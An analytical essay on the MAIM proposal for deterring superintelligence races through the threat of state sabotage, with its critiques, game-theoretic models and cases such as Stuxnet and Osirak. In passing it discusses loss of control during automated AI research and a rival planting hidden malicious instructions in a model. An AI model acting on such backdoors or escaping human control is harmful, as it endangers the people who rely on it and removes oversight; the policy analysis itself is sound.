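In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers would threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty, and that a bid for AI dominance would therefore bring a confrontation instead of a secure peace. Their paper challenges the premise that rivals will not strike first, and it does not come from opponents of American power. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which worked for both AI companies and the Pentagon.

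### Why a rival would interfere

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes the dilemma that one country's superintelligence project would create for its rivals. The country may be able to overpower everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and if it loses control, the system may endanger every country, including the one that built it. Rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, so they don't need to know which would happen.

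A Chinese leader who thinks nobody can control superintelligence therefore has as much reason to interfere as one who expects the Americans to control it perfectly. But a leader who thinks AI will remain a useful product, like better software, has no reason to take that risk.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They expect even allies to worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Such a recursion is the most likely way for a lead of a few months to turn into dominance. The builder would also be most likely to lose control at that stage, because people would be checking very little of the work.

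The next step in the argument is that AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a government can neither hide them nor easily put them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a deep underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. A rival could sabotage it during those extra years, and could still bribe its employees or hack its computers once it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have remarkably lax security, and that a great power could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

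A country could reduce these weaknesses with enough time and money. But a country that is racing has little time, and its rivals can catch up while it works on protection.

If rivals have both the motive and the means to stop a project, its builders should expect them to try. The attempt at a monopoly would then either fail or succeed only after a dangerous struggle. Katzke and Futerman reached a similar conclusion about racing and took it as a reason for an agreement not to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could itself hold everybody back, at least for a while.

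### The case against a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues apply this reasoning to the congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They say the proposal assumes that rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everyone), when they could try to prevent both. They think that an effort to build a superweapon and control the world would provoke hostile countermeasures and so undermine the stability it was meant to secure.

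One of their diagrams traces what might follow from such a project. In one branch, the United States gets ahead of China without being sabotaged and keeps control of its AI, but the AI never produces a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still condemns the bid for dominance as a severe escalation. They regard extreme escalation as the typical result of a Manhattan Project and human extinction as the worst.

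Merging the American companies could make this worse. When several companies sell chatbots and programming tools, a Chinese analyst may be unsure whether a large training run has any military purpose. A government programme whose declared aim is to reach superintelligence first would remove that doubt. It would also concentrate the best researchers and chips in fewer places.

Aschenbrenner's tighter security would probably help against spies and hackers, but guarding a desert site doesn't make it harder to hit with a missile. He could more plausibly reply that China will feel threatened whether the work happens in one project or five. If so, the paper's argument counts against any serious American attempt at a monopoly, and only somewhat more against a centralised one.

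### From spying to air strikes

Rivals would not begin by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses, on which each step is more visible and more dangerous than the one before:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the other side is building and how far it has got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly make the project go wrong, in a way its owners might take for an ordinary technical failure.
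3. **Open cyberattack.** The rival disrupts data centres or their power supply and accepts that everyone will know something has happened.
4. **Physical attack.** The rival strikes the data centres themselves.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The rival threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cheaper methods should work, and they deny advocating any attacks. They hope that if everyone understands the threat, nobody will need to carry it out.

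Governments have used the lower steps against nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Germany's programme in the Second World War, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Most of these operations delayed the programme without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but Iran later installed many more.

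Data centres have also become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The bombing shows that a government at war will target data centres, but not that a government at peace would attack them to stop an AI project.

### A description and a proposal

The paper claims that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, because each could disrupt the other's projects and would do so if it felt sufficiently threatened. It also claims that governments can and should turn this into a stable arrangement. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney calls these claims descriptive MAIM and normative MAIM. They are easy to confuse, but someone could accept either claim without the other. For example, they might agree that MAIM describes the world today but think the arrangement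 too dangerous to encourage.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the descriptive claim into three steps and estimates a probability for each. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. If China does attack, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The probability that all three steps hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

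On his figures, the chance that China attacks is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and the chance that China attacks and the United States presses on anyway is about 17 per cent. In that case the argument fails, and the result may well be the worst of the possibilities. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show why a government has to ask both whether China would interfere and what would happen next.

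The absence of sabotage is poor evidence for or against the descriptive claim. The threat of sabotage may be working, or governments may not think any project is close enough to superintelligence to be worth attacking. They may also be relying on theft to keep up.

For the arrangement to be stable, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and sabotage it if necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to get there:

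- Governments should explain the ladder of responses to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- They should improve their ability to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, so that they are less tempted to use missiles.
- They should build the largest data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
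- They should use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services.
- They should keep large numbers of AI chips away from rogue states and extremists, whom threats might not deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that countries should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. They want governments to discuss red lines, and suggest a fully automated AI research programme as an obvious one. They accept that some ambiguity is useful. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold.

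Deterrence could start without a treaty, since each country can develop the means to spy and sabotage on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would lead to one, because countries that can already stop each other's projects have a reason to accept inspections. Deterrence only needs to hold for some years, until governments have a system they can verify. This partly answers the question of how to enforce an agreement against a superpower, which Scher and his colleagues found difficult. The threat of sabotage would already be in place, and the agreement would set rules for when to use it.

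Deterrence is one of the paper's three parts, alongside nonproliferation and competitiveness. To keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to track advanced chips and stop smuggling, guard model weights like classified information, and require developers to build safeguards against misuse. For competitiveness, they want the United States to make more AI chips at home in case it loses access to Taiwan's, adopt AI in its armed forces, write clear laws for AI agents, and soften the economic effects of automation. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want much of this too. But better security for model weights also makes a project harder to spy on and disrupt, so the programme is consistent only if that security can stop criminals and terrorists without shutting out a great power's intelligence service.

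### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a deliberate echo of mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To destroy the other's cities and armed forces | To disable the other's AI project |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the project gives its owner dominance |
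| What follows if it acts | Probably the end of both countries | A delay, and perhaps retaliation or war |
| What each side must leave exposed | Its population | Its most advanced AI projects |

A nuclear threat deters because the punishment would far outweigh anything an attacker could gain. The threat in MAIM is mainly that sabotage would deny a country what it hoped to gain from its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, and say that it requires neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. Critics doubt that the threat of losing the project would deter a country, since complying would mean giving the project up anyway.

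A formal comparison in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain what sabotage might add. Suppose that a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π. If it succeeds, the attacker gains V, and if it fails, the attacker suffers destruction D. Mounting the strike costs I in either case. Attacking is then worthwhile only if V is greater than

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

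Suppose an attacker loses 10 by striking and another 1,000 in destruction if the strike fails. A strike with an even chance of success is then worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 1,020. If the chance of success falls to one in ten, the prize has to exceed 9,100. A secure second strike makes success very unlikely, so each side can wait.

In the model of the race to AGI, waiting offers no such protection. The winner dominates everyone else, the loser cannot retaliate afterwards, and a country that holds back does nothing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Reliable sabotage would provide that protection, because a country confident that it could stop its rival at the last moment could let the rival go first, much as a country with hidden submarines can let an enemy build more missiles. But unlike a submarine commander waiting to retaliate, it would have to act before the rival won, so it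 would need to know how close the rival was.

MAIM would add to nuclear deterrence rather than replace it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a second vulnerability that the great powers share. If AI cannot overcome a nuclear arsenal, nuclear deterrence still protects each of them, and they have less reason to risk war over AI.

### Preventive attack

Scholars of war call an attack pre-emptive when a government believes that its enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first, and preventive when it wants to stop a rival from growing stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption", but by this distinction most of what they describe is prevention. Many governments accept that a country may defend itself against an imminent assault, while far fewer accept a right to preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja try to answer this objection by arguing that seeking total dominance through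 superintelligence could itself count as an act of war.

The commitment problem gives a declining power a motive for preventive attack. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, calls this the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. He counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as preventive attacks, along with missile strikes, and the targets could include chip factories, power supplies and individual researchers. Leaders would attack only if they felt threatened enough to consider force and also judged the likely consequences acceptable, and many rivals feel threatened without attacking.

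Leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than what it can do. If China wrongly thought that an American system was about to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it might attack. It might also ignore a system that really could do so. The newsletter Import AI notes that people who advise governments could help leaders prepare by telling them how powerful AI may become, but could also give them the idea that a rival's project is worth attacking.

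China may also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. That strategy would make espionage a priority and sabotage counterproductive. Hendrycks and Khoja consider Russia a different case. It has a weak AI industry and little prospect of catching up, so if it could neither disrupt American projects nor steal from them, it might prefer war.

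Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise a pacifist, favoured preventive action against the Soviet Union while the United States alone had the bomb, and that American officials later considered attacking China's nuclear programme. The United States held back in both cases, and both countries got the bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and nobody has bombed the nuclear programme of a country that already had them. The sabotage of North Korea suggests that governments are more willing to use covert methods against a nuclear-armed country, so the lower steps of the ladder are much easier to imagine between the United States and China than an air strike.

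The leading country might also be the one to attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but they find it more likely that a country would fight to preserve its monopoly on AGI than that another would fight to prevent one. This makes sense, because a country that already has AGI knows what AGI can do and may have better weapons, while a lagging country has to act on a forecast.

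American experts are openly discussing the possibility. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes says that if China made a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly before China had AGI. If Washington reserves this option for itself, it should expect that Beijing may consider it too.

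### When an attack would be worth the risk

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A rival attacks if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *W*.

Here *q* is the chance the project will make its owner dominant, *s* is the share of that chance that sabotage would remove, and *L* is the loss the rival would suffer from being dominated. *C* is the cost of the sabotage operation, *r* is the chance it escalates into war, and *W* is the loss the rival would suffer in that war. The left side is therefore the loss the rival can expect to avoid through sabotage, and the right side is the loss it can expect to incur.

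Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.5, *s* is 0.6 and *L* is 100, while *C* is 2, *r* is 0.1 and *W* is 100. The rival expects an attack to avert a loss of 30 and cause a loss of 12, so it attacks. If better protection reduces *s* to 0.2, the rival expects to avert a loss of only 10 and leaves the project alone. Sabotage is worthwhile when *s* is above 0.24, so it can be worthwhile even if it usually fails.

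This calculation leaves out the danger that the builder will lose control. Suppose the chance of that is a further 0.2, the outcome would be just as bad for the rival, and sabotage would reduce both risks by the same share. Even with *s* at 0.2, the rival now expects to avoid a loss of 14, which is more than 12, so it attacks.

The rule can also show how a rival might choose between steps on the ladder. The next table treats the original example as an open cyberattack and adds a covert operation and a missile strike, again with illustrative numbers. The covert operation removes 0.2 of the danger at an expected cost of 3. The missile strike removes 0.9 of it, but its expected cost is 55, mostly because it has an even chance of starting a war. Each result is the loss avoided minus the expected cost.

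| Chance that the project brings dominance | Covert sabotage | Open cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −37 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 18 | −10 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 42 | 26 |

When the project's success looks remote, only covert sabotage is worthwhile. As success gets closer, an open cyberattack becomes the best choice. A missile strike is never the best choice in this table, but in the last row it is still much better than doing nothing. If the project's owner made both kinds of cyberattack useless, the rival's best remaining option would be the missile strike. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja worry about heavy protection, and why Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to have the highest possible cybersecurity.

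These results depend heavily on how bad the war would be. In the examples, it is exactly as bad as being dominated. If the rival's leaders thought it three times as bad, the open cyberattack in the original example would carry an expected loss of 32 to avoid a loss of 30, so they would hold back. A nuclear war could easily be more than three times as bad as American dominance. The chance of escalation is also uncertain. The leaders might put it at 1 per cent for an untraceable cyberattack and far higher for missiles landing in Texas.

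Aschenbrenner foresaw much of this nine months before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In a note to his warning about first strikes, he wrote that until whoever was ahead pulled away for good, there would be a limited time in which everyone had a big incentive to disable the enemy's superintelligence clusters, before the enemy could use them to build drone swarms or an impenetrable missile defence. He thought there was a real chance that this would happen during a world war, because he expected AGI in the same years that some analysts expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made. He compared the situation to a Cold War in which nearly all the world's uranium was in Berlin.

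Under the rule, his offer to China would make such attacks less likely by reducing *L*, the loss from being dominated. In the original example, China would not attack if the offer cut that loss from 100 to below 40. The offer would therefore not have to make defeat attractive, but China would have to believe most of it.

But waiting to make the offer until victory is certain is risky, because *q* rises as an American victory becomes more likely, so China could decide to attack well before the outcome was clear. His plan for much tighter security would lower *s* by making sabotage harder, but it would also raise *q* by stopping China from keeping up through theft.

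## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

For MAIM to work, a government must find out how close a foreign project is to superintelligence and decide when it has gone too far. It must then disrupt the project badly enough to matter without starting a war. Critics questioned each of these steps within weeks of the proposal's publication in March 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered them that September. Some of their answers are good, but together they defend a weaker claim than the original.

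### What a rival could see

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published one of the earliest criticisms. Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, including that no government is likely to have intelligence about a rival's AI reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

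Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains why governments would have poor intelligence on a rival's AI progress. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much, and satellites cannot detect them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A breakthrough might also come too fast for a rival to confirm, or at any of a dozen companies. A government that feared sabotage could spread false reports that it was behind.

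A state could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies miss a new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's project has reached the danger point, and that an intelligence agency raises the alarm in 90 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. An alarm would then be correct only about 32 per cent of the time. To be right more often than not, the agency would have to raise the alarm in fewer than about 5 per cent of harmless cases. Leaders might accept a 32 per cent chance of being right for a quiet cyberattack, but surely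 not for a missile strike.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to admit inspectors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), in which David Abecassis gives his own views rather than the institute's, objects that this is circular. A government needs to see a violation before it can threaten to punish it, but under this plan it can inspect only after its threats have worked. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

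Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare attacks on data centres whatever the official policy is. They add that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it and respond.

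This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the danger would disappear if nobody mentioned MAIM. But a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects will probably act on doubtful evidence more readily than one that hasn't. MAIM makes things safer only if the inspections come soon enough to outweigh that added risk.

So far, outsiders have often learned about new models late. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for about two months before selected partners got it, which is as long as the short lead that Aschenbrenner fears. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation, so it presumably considers present methods inadequate.

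### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable event, the launch of a weapon. Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equivalent. The United States could approach superintelligence in many steps, each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

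Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold for sabotage at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis replies that this is the last point at which anyone could react. Ordinary automated programming might be only a short step from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, and some people expect the recursion to be too fast to stop.

An earlier line has different problems, because a foreign government would have to judge from a distance whether a company had crossed it. A company that trains a model to be a better programmer also makes it better at AI research, whether or not it means to. Even developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after the main training run by giving it better tools.

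Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. Courts, for instance, enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably". Delaney, who collects arguments on both sides, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. NATO has no published rule for when it will shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

An ambiguous threat can deter, but it works best when everyone would recognise a serious violation once it had happened. Everyone would notice a blackout across Texas, but not a rise from 80 to 90 per cent in the share of AI research that machines do. By September 2026 Amodei was saying publicly that AI increasingly helped to build its successors, and the Chinese company Zhipu said it wanted its next model to train itself entirely. No government publicly treated either statement as a reason for sabotage. This is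 consistent with the line being too far ahead to matter yet, but also with states going on to cross it gradually without a response.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count chips, and a country without them cannot start recursive AI self-improvement. The drawback is that everyone would get some of AI's benefits later. He later helped write the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which limits training and unmonitored chips.

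### How much delay sabotage would cause

The RAND critics doubt that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere, and that developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

Interfering with the training itself may achieve even less. Developers watch a model's performance closely and save copies of it during training. If they save one every day and take three weeks to notice that somebody has corrupted the training, they lose about three weeks' work, even if the run has lasted months.

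Abecassis has also seen two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides' projects slowed down but continued. He admits that this is a small sample. The results also depended on assumptions about how well sabotage works, so the exercises are better evidence of what leaders might try than of what would succeed.

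Delaney gives reasons to expect sabotage to achieve more, besides the difficulty of protecting very large data centres. China might hide malicious instructions in an American model, or simply claim that it had. The United States might then not dare to connect its superintelligence to its weapons. The most extreme option, a nuclear explosion high above the country, could damage electronics over a wide area and set AI back by years, but it would be a nuclear attack, with all the risks that carries.

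Even temporary sabotage could change who wins. The American lead in late 2026 was between six months and a year, so an attack that delayed American companies by nine months could wipe out most or all of it if Chinese companies carried on. If each side delayed the other by nine months, the lead would be unchanged and superintelligence would come nine months later.

Deterring a project is harder than delaying it. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a government that gives up its AI project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue in case the sabotage fails. If it values dominance at 20 times what the project costs, racing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 5 per cent, so to deter it, the rival's sabotage would have to succeed at least 95 per cent of the time. Abecassis notes that leaders are often more cautious than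 this calculation implies, and might be put off by a high chance of losing an enormous investment. But the fear that a rival will achieve dominance first could make them more reckless.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Threats tied to the riskiest methods might push that state towards safer ones. It would have to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. If it refused all negotiation, other governments would at least know what kind of state they were dealing with.

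Those benefits are real, but they fall well short of showing that a bid for monopoly would fail or lead to a dangerous struggle. An American government that expected sabotage to cause only delay and expense would have little reason to give up its lead.

### Whether an attack would stay limited

A country can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer some risk of American dominance to some risk of nuclear war.

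One of Hendrycks and Khoja's examples can be used against them. They cite American nuclear threats, and the fact that nobody has taken down the American power grid, as evidence that a vague red line can deter. But those threats seem to deter destructive cyberattacks on American infrastructure, which would include an open cyberattack on a large data centre. If the same fear protects data centres, a rival would be left with only the quietest forms of sabotage.

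Sabotage and hacking would be much harder to deter than bombing. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but a saboteur or hacker might hope to stay hidden. The threat of retaliation in kind might not frighten a country that is losing the race, because it would gladly lose its own AI programme to destroy a better one. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse, and its rival might not believe the threat.

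Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent whoever is responsible. That is true of the loss itself, but they also want early, limited attacks to warn that a project has crossed a line. An anonymous warning is hard to obey, because the victim can't tell who is objecting or what would satisfy them. If the attacker reveals itself, the warning is clear, but the victim knows whom to retaliate against.

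Delaney notes that a strike meant only to slow research might also look like the start of a wider war, because AI data centres are closely tied to economic and military power. Mueller offers some reassurance, arguing that leaders seldom go to war when they know the risk is large and that big wars between great powers are the easiest to deter. He worries more about small attacks, which look safe but can escalate.

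### Hiding and hurrying

A state that fears sabotage could hide its work, protect it or finish sooner. The RAND critics warn that a project which reaches superintelligence before a rival attacks may be able to prevent the attack. Suppose a rival needs four months to detect the final stage of a project, confirm it and prepare an attack. A careful project would spend six months in that stage, but by skipping most of its safety tests it could finish in three, before the rival was ready. The threat of sabotage would then encourage haste that makes a loss of control more likely.

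A rival that foresees this will want to attack earlier, on weaker evidence. Arnold describes how the fear could become self-reinforcing, because each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence and so is tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja also fear an opaque, heavily protected race, and hope that communication and inspections would prevent one. But those measures would have to be in place before either side felt it was running out of time.

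Part of the disagreement is whether restraint under MAIM could be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Nuclear deterrence comes close, because a state that launches first can expect to be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state could easily be tempted to race in secret, because it would risk damage to its project but might win dominance.

The stable outcome of an AI rivalry may be an unpleasant one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up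 for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

The mutual sabotage in Root's simplest game resembles what Abecassis saw in the exercises. It might last a long time, but it isn't deterrence, because the attacks keep happening. Root's last result suggests that MAIM would hold up better between governments that feared superintelligence itself, and not just each other's possession of it.

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI when nobody knows how close anyone else is, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same volume, replies that racing already leads companies to cut corners. Fear of sabotage would give a state reasons to move fast but not to be transparent, so it would probably produce the haste that worries Brundage without the transparency that Kreps wants.

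### The rest of Hendrycks and Khoja's answer

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. This reply has some merit, but it would do little to keep the peace, because a government whose data centres had been sabotaged would decide for itself who had started the conflict.

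Wildeford and Delaney observed that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted it only after two atomic bombings and years of crises, and they will have far less time to adjust if a recursion takes months.

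Another reply concerns whether leaders would understand the stakes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts already do and that we should assume the same of Chinese analysts. Mazarr thinks neither side is behaving as if it expected a sudden shift in power, and that Chinese experts mostly foresee a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. The November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, which warned of an intelligence explosion, slightly weakens his point. But even if analysts understand the argument, that is little evidence that a president would risk a war because of it.

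The most persuasive part of their answer is that the ability to sabotage could give a treaty the enforcement it would otherwise lack. Abecassis largely agrees. He credits *Superintelligence Strategy* with the insight that states will not sit idly by, but wants deterrence to start earlier and cover more. The two sides differ here mainly over the threshold for deterrence.

### Osirak, Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

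Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Governments have attacked nuclear programmes often enough to give some idea of what sabotage achieves.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Iraq lost its most visible route to plutonium, but the reactor had been under international inspection and was not well suited to making bombs. After the attack, Saddam Hussein set up a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq may have been within a few years of a weapon. The war and later inspections ended the programme. Historians disagree about whether the Israeli strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer.

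The Stuxnet worm, which outsiders discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Abecassis estimates that it affected about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years. Iran replaced the broken machines, and by 2013 it had roughly twice as many installed as before the attack.

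In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States then bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors, who could no longer account for its stock of highly enriched uranium.

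| Attack | Delay | What the target did next | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Disputed; possibly none | Started a larger, secret programme | None with Israel at the time; Iraq was already fighting Iran |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Almost nothing to about two years | Replaced the centrifuges and added thousands more | None; American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on US banks |
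| Iran, June 2025 | A few months to two years | Shut out inspectors; its later effort is hard to judge | Twelve days of fighting; open conflict with the United States again by March 2026 |

These attacks each delayed the target's programme by at most a couple of years, and in two of the three cases the target clearly enlarged its programme afterwards. They also made the programmes harder to monitor. Iraq continued its work in secret after the Osirak strike, and Iran shut out inspectors in 2025, which is a bad sign for a proposal that relies on each side seeing what the other is doing.

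The comparison with Iran looks worse for Hendrycks and Khoja now than when they made it in September 2025. They could then describe a short war that had ended in a ceasefire. Six months later the United States and Iran were fighting again, and Iran was bombing American-owned data centres in the Gulf.

But a list of attacks is a poor test of deterrence, because it leaves out every case in which the threat alone was enough. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing nuclear warheads in 2003, the year the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. Fear of attack may well have contributed to both decisions.

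A two-year delay would also matter more in AI than it did in these cases. Iran had been enriching uranium for almost two decades by 2025, and nobody was racing it to a first bomb. In AI, two years is more than twice the gap between the United States and China in late 2026.

None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and this is the greatest difficulty in applying the cases to the United States and China.

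### Preparing for a rival's breakthrough

If sabotage is unreliable and dangerous, a country might prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough. Frelinger and Mueller call this "AGI Rideout" and model it on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry hard to disrupt and get better at quickly countering new AI-enabled weapons, but it would not try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards.

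Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, the opposite of MAIM. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep up in development, and protect the rest of society, from power grids to disaster relief. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it depends on each side's readiness to attack first rather than its ability to retaliate after an attack.

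Protecting AI projects weakens the case for sabotage because an attack would remove a smaller share of the danger. If China also prepared to withstand an American breakthrough, it would lose less by coming second and would have less reason to attack. The strategy therefore works best if both sides adopt it. The United States should want China to do so, even though that would make China harder to coerce.

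Mueller's chapter describes the drawbacks of defending against sabotage. A country pays for defences in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and a defence with one weak point may be worth little because an attacker will target that point. Private companies may also refuse to sacrifice efficiency to guard against dangers they don't believe in. And a country cannot both protect its AI well enough to make attacks hopeless and, as Hendrycks and Khoja would prefer, leave it exposed to reassure its rivals.

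This protection might not reassure Beijing. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog critique of AGI Rideout, suggests that China could read the same measures as preparation for a breakout. It also objects that RAND criticises MAIM for assuming governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet proposes an intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI early. This second objection is weaker, because noticing that a rival is testing a new kind of drone is easier than working out how close its best model is to superintelligence, and a defender who spots the drone can build something to stop it.

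A bigger problem is that resilience takes time. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy makes sense if many of the advantages of advanced AI take years to become usable, as Mazarr expects. If a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power within months, the strategy would have little time to work. It also does nothing to stop a rival from building a system that nobody can control. It therefore protects better against losing a race than against the dangers that lead Abecassis to want a halt.

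### Signs of government planning

There is little public evidence that governments plan to attack AI projects because of what those projects might become. Iran's attacks on data centres came during a war that had other causes. The recommendation that Washington rehearse strikes on Chinese data centres came from a think tank rather than the government. Cyber commands presumably study such targets, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but they also study nearly everything else a rival owns.

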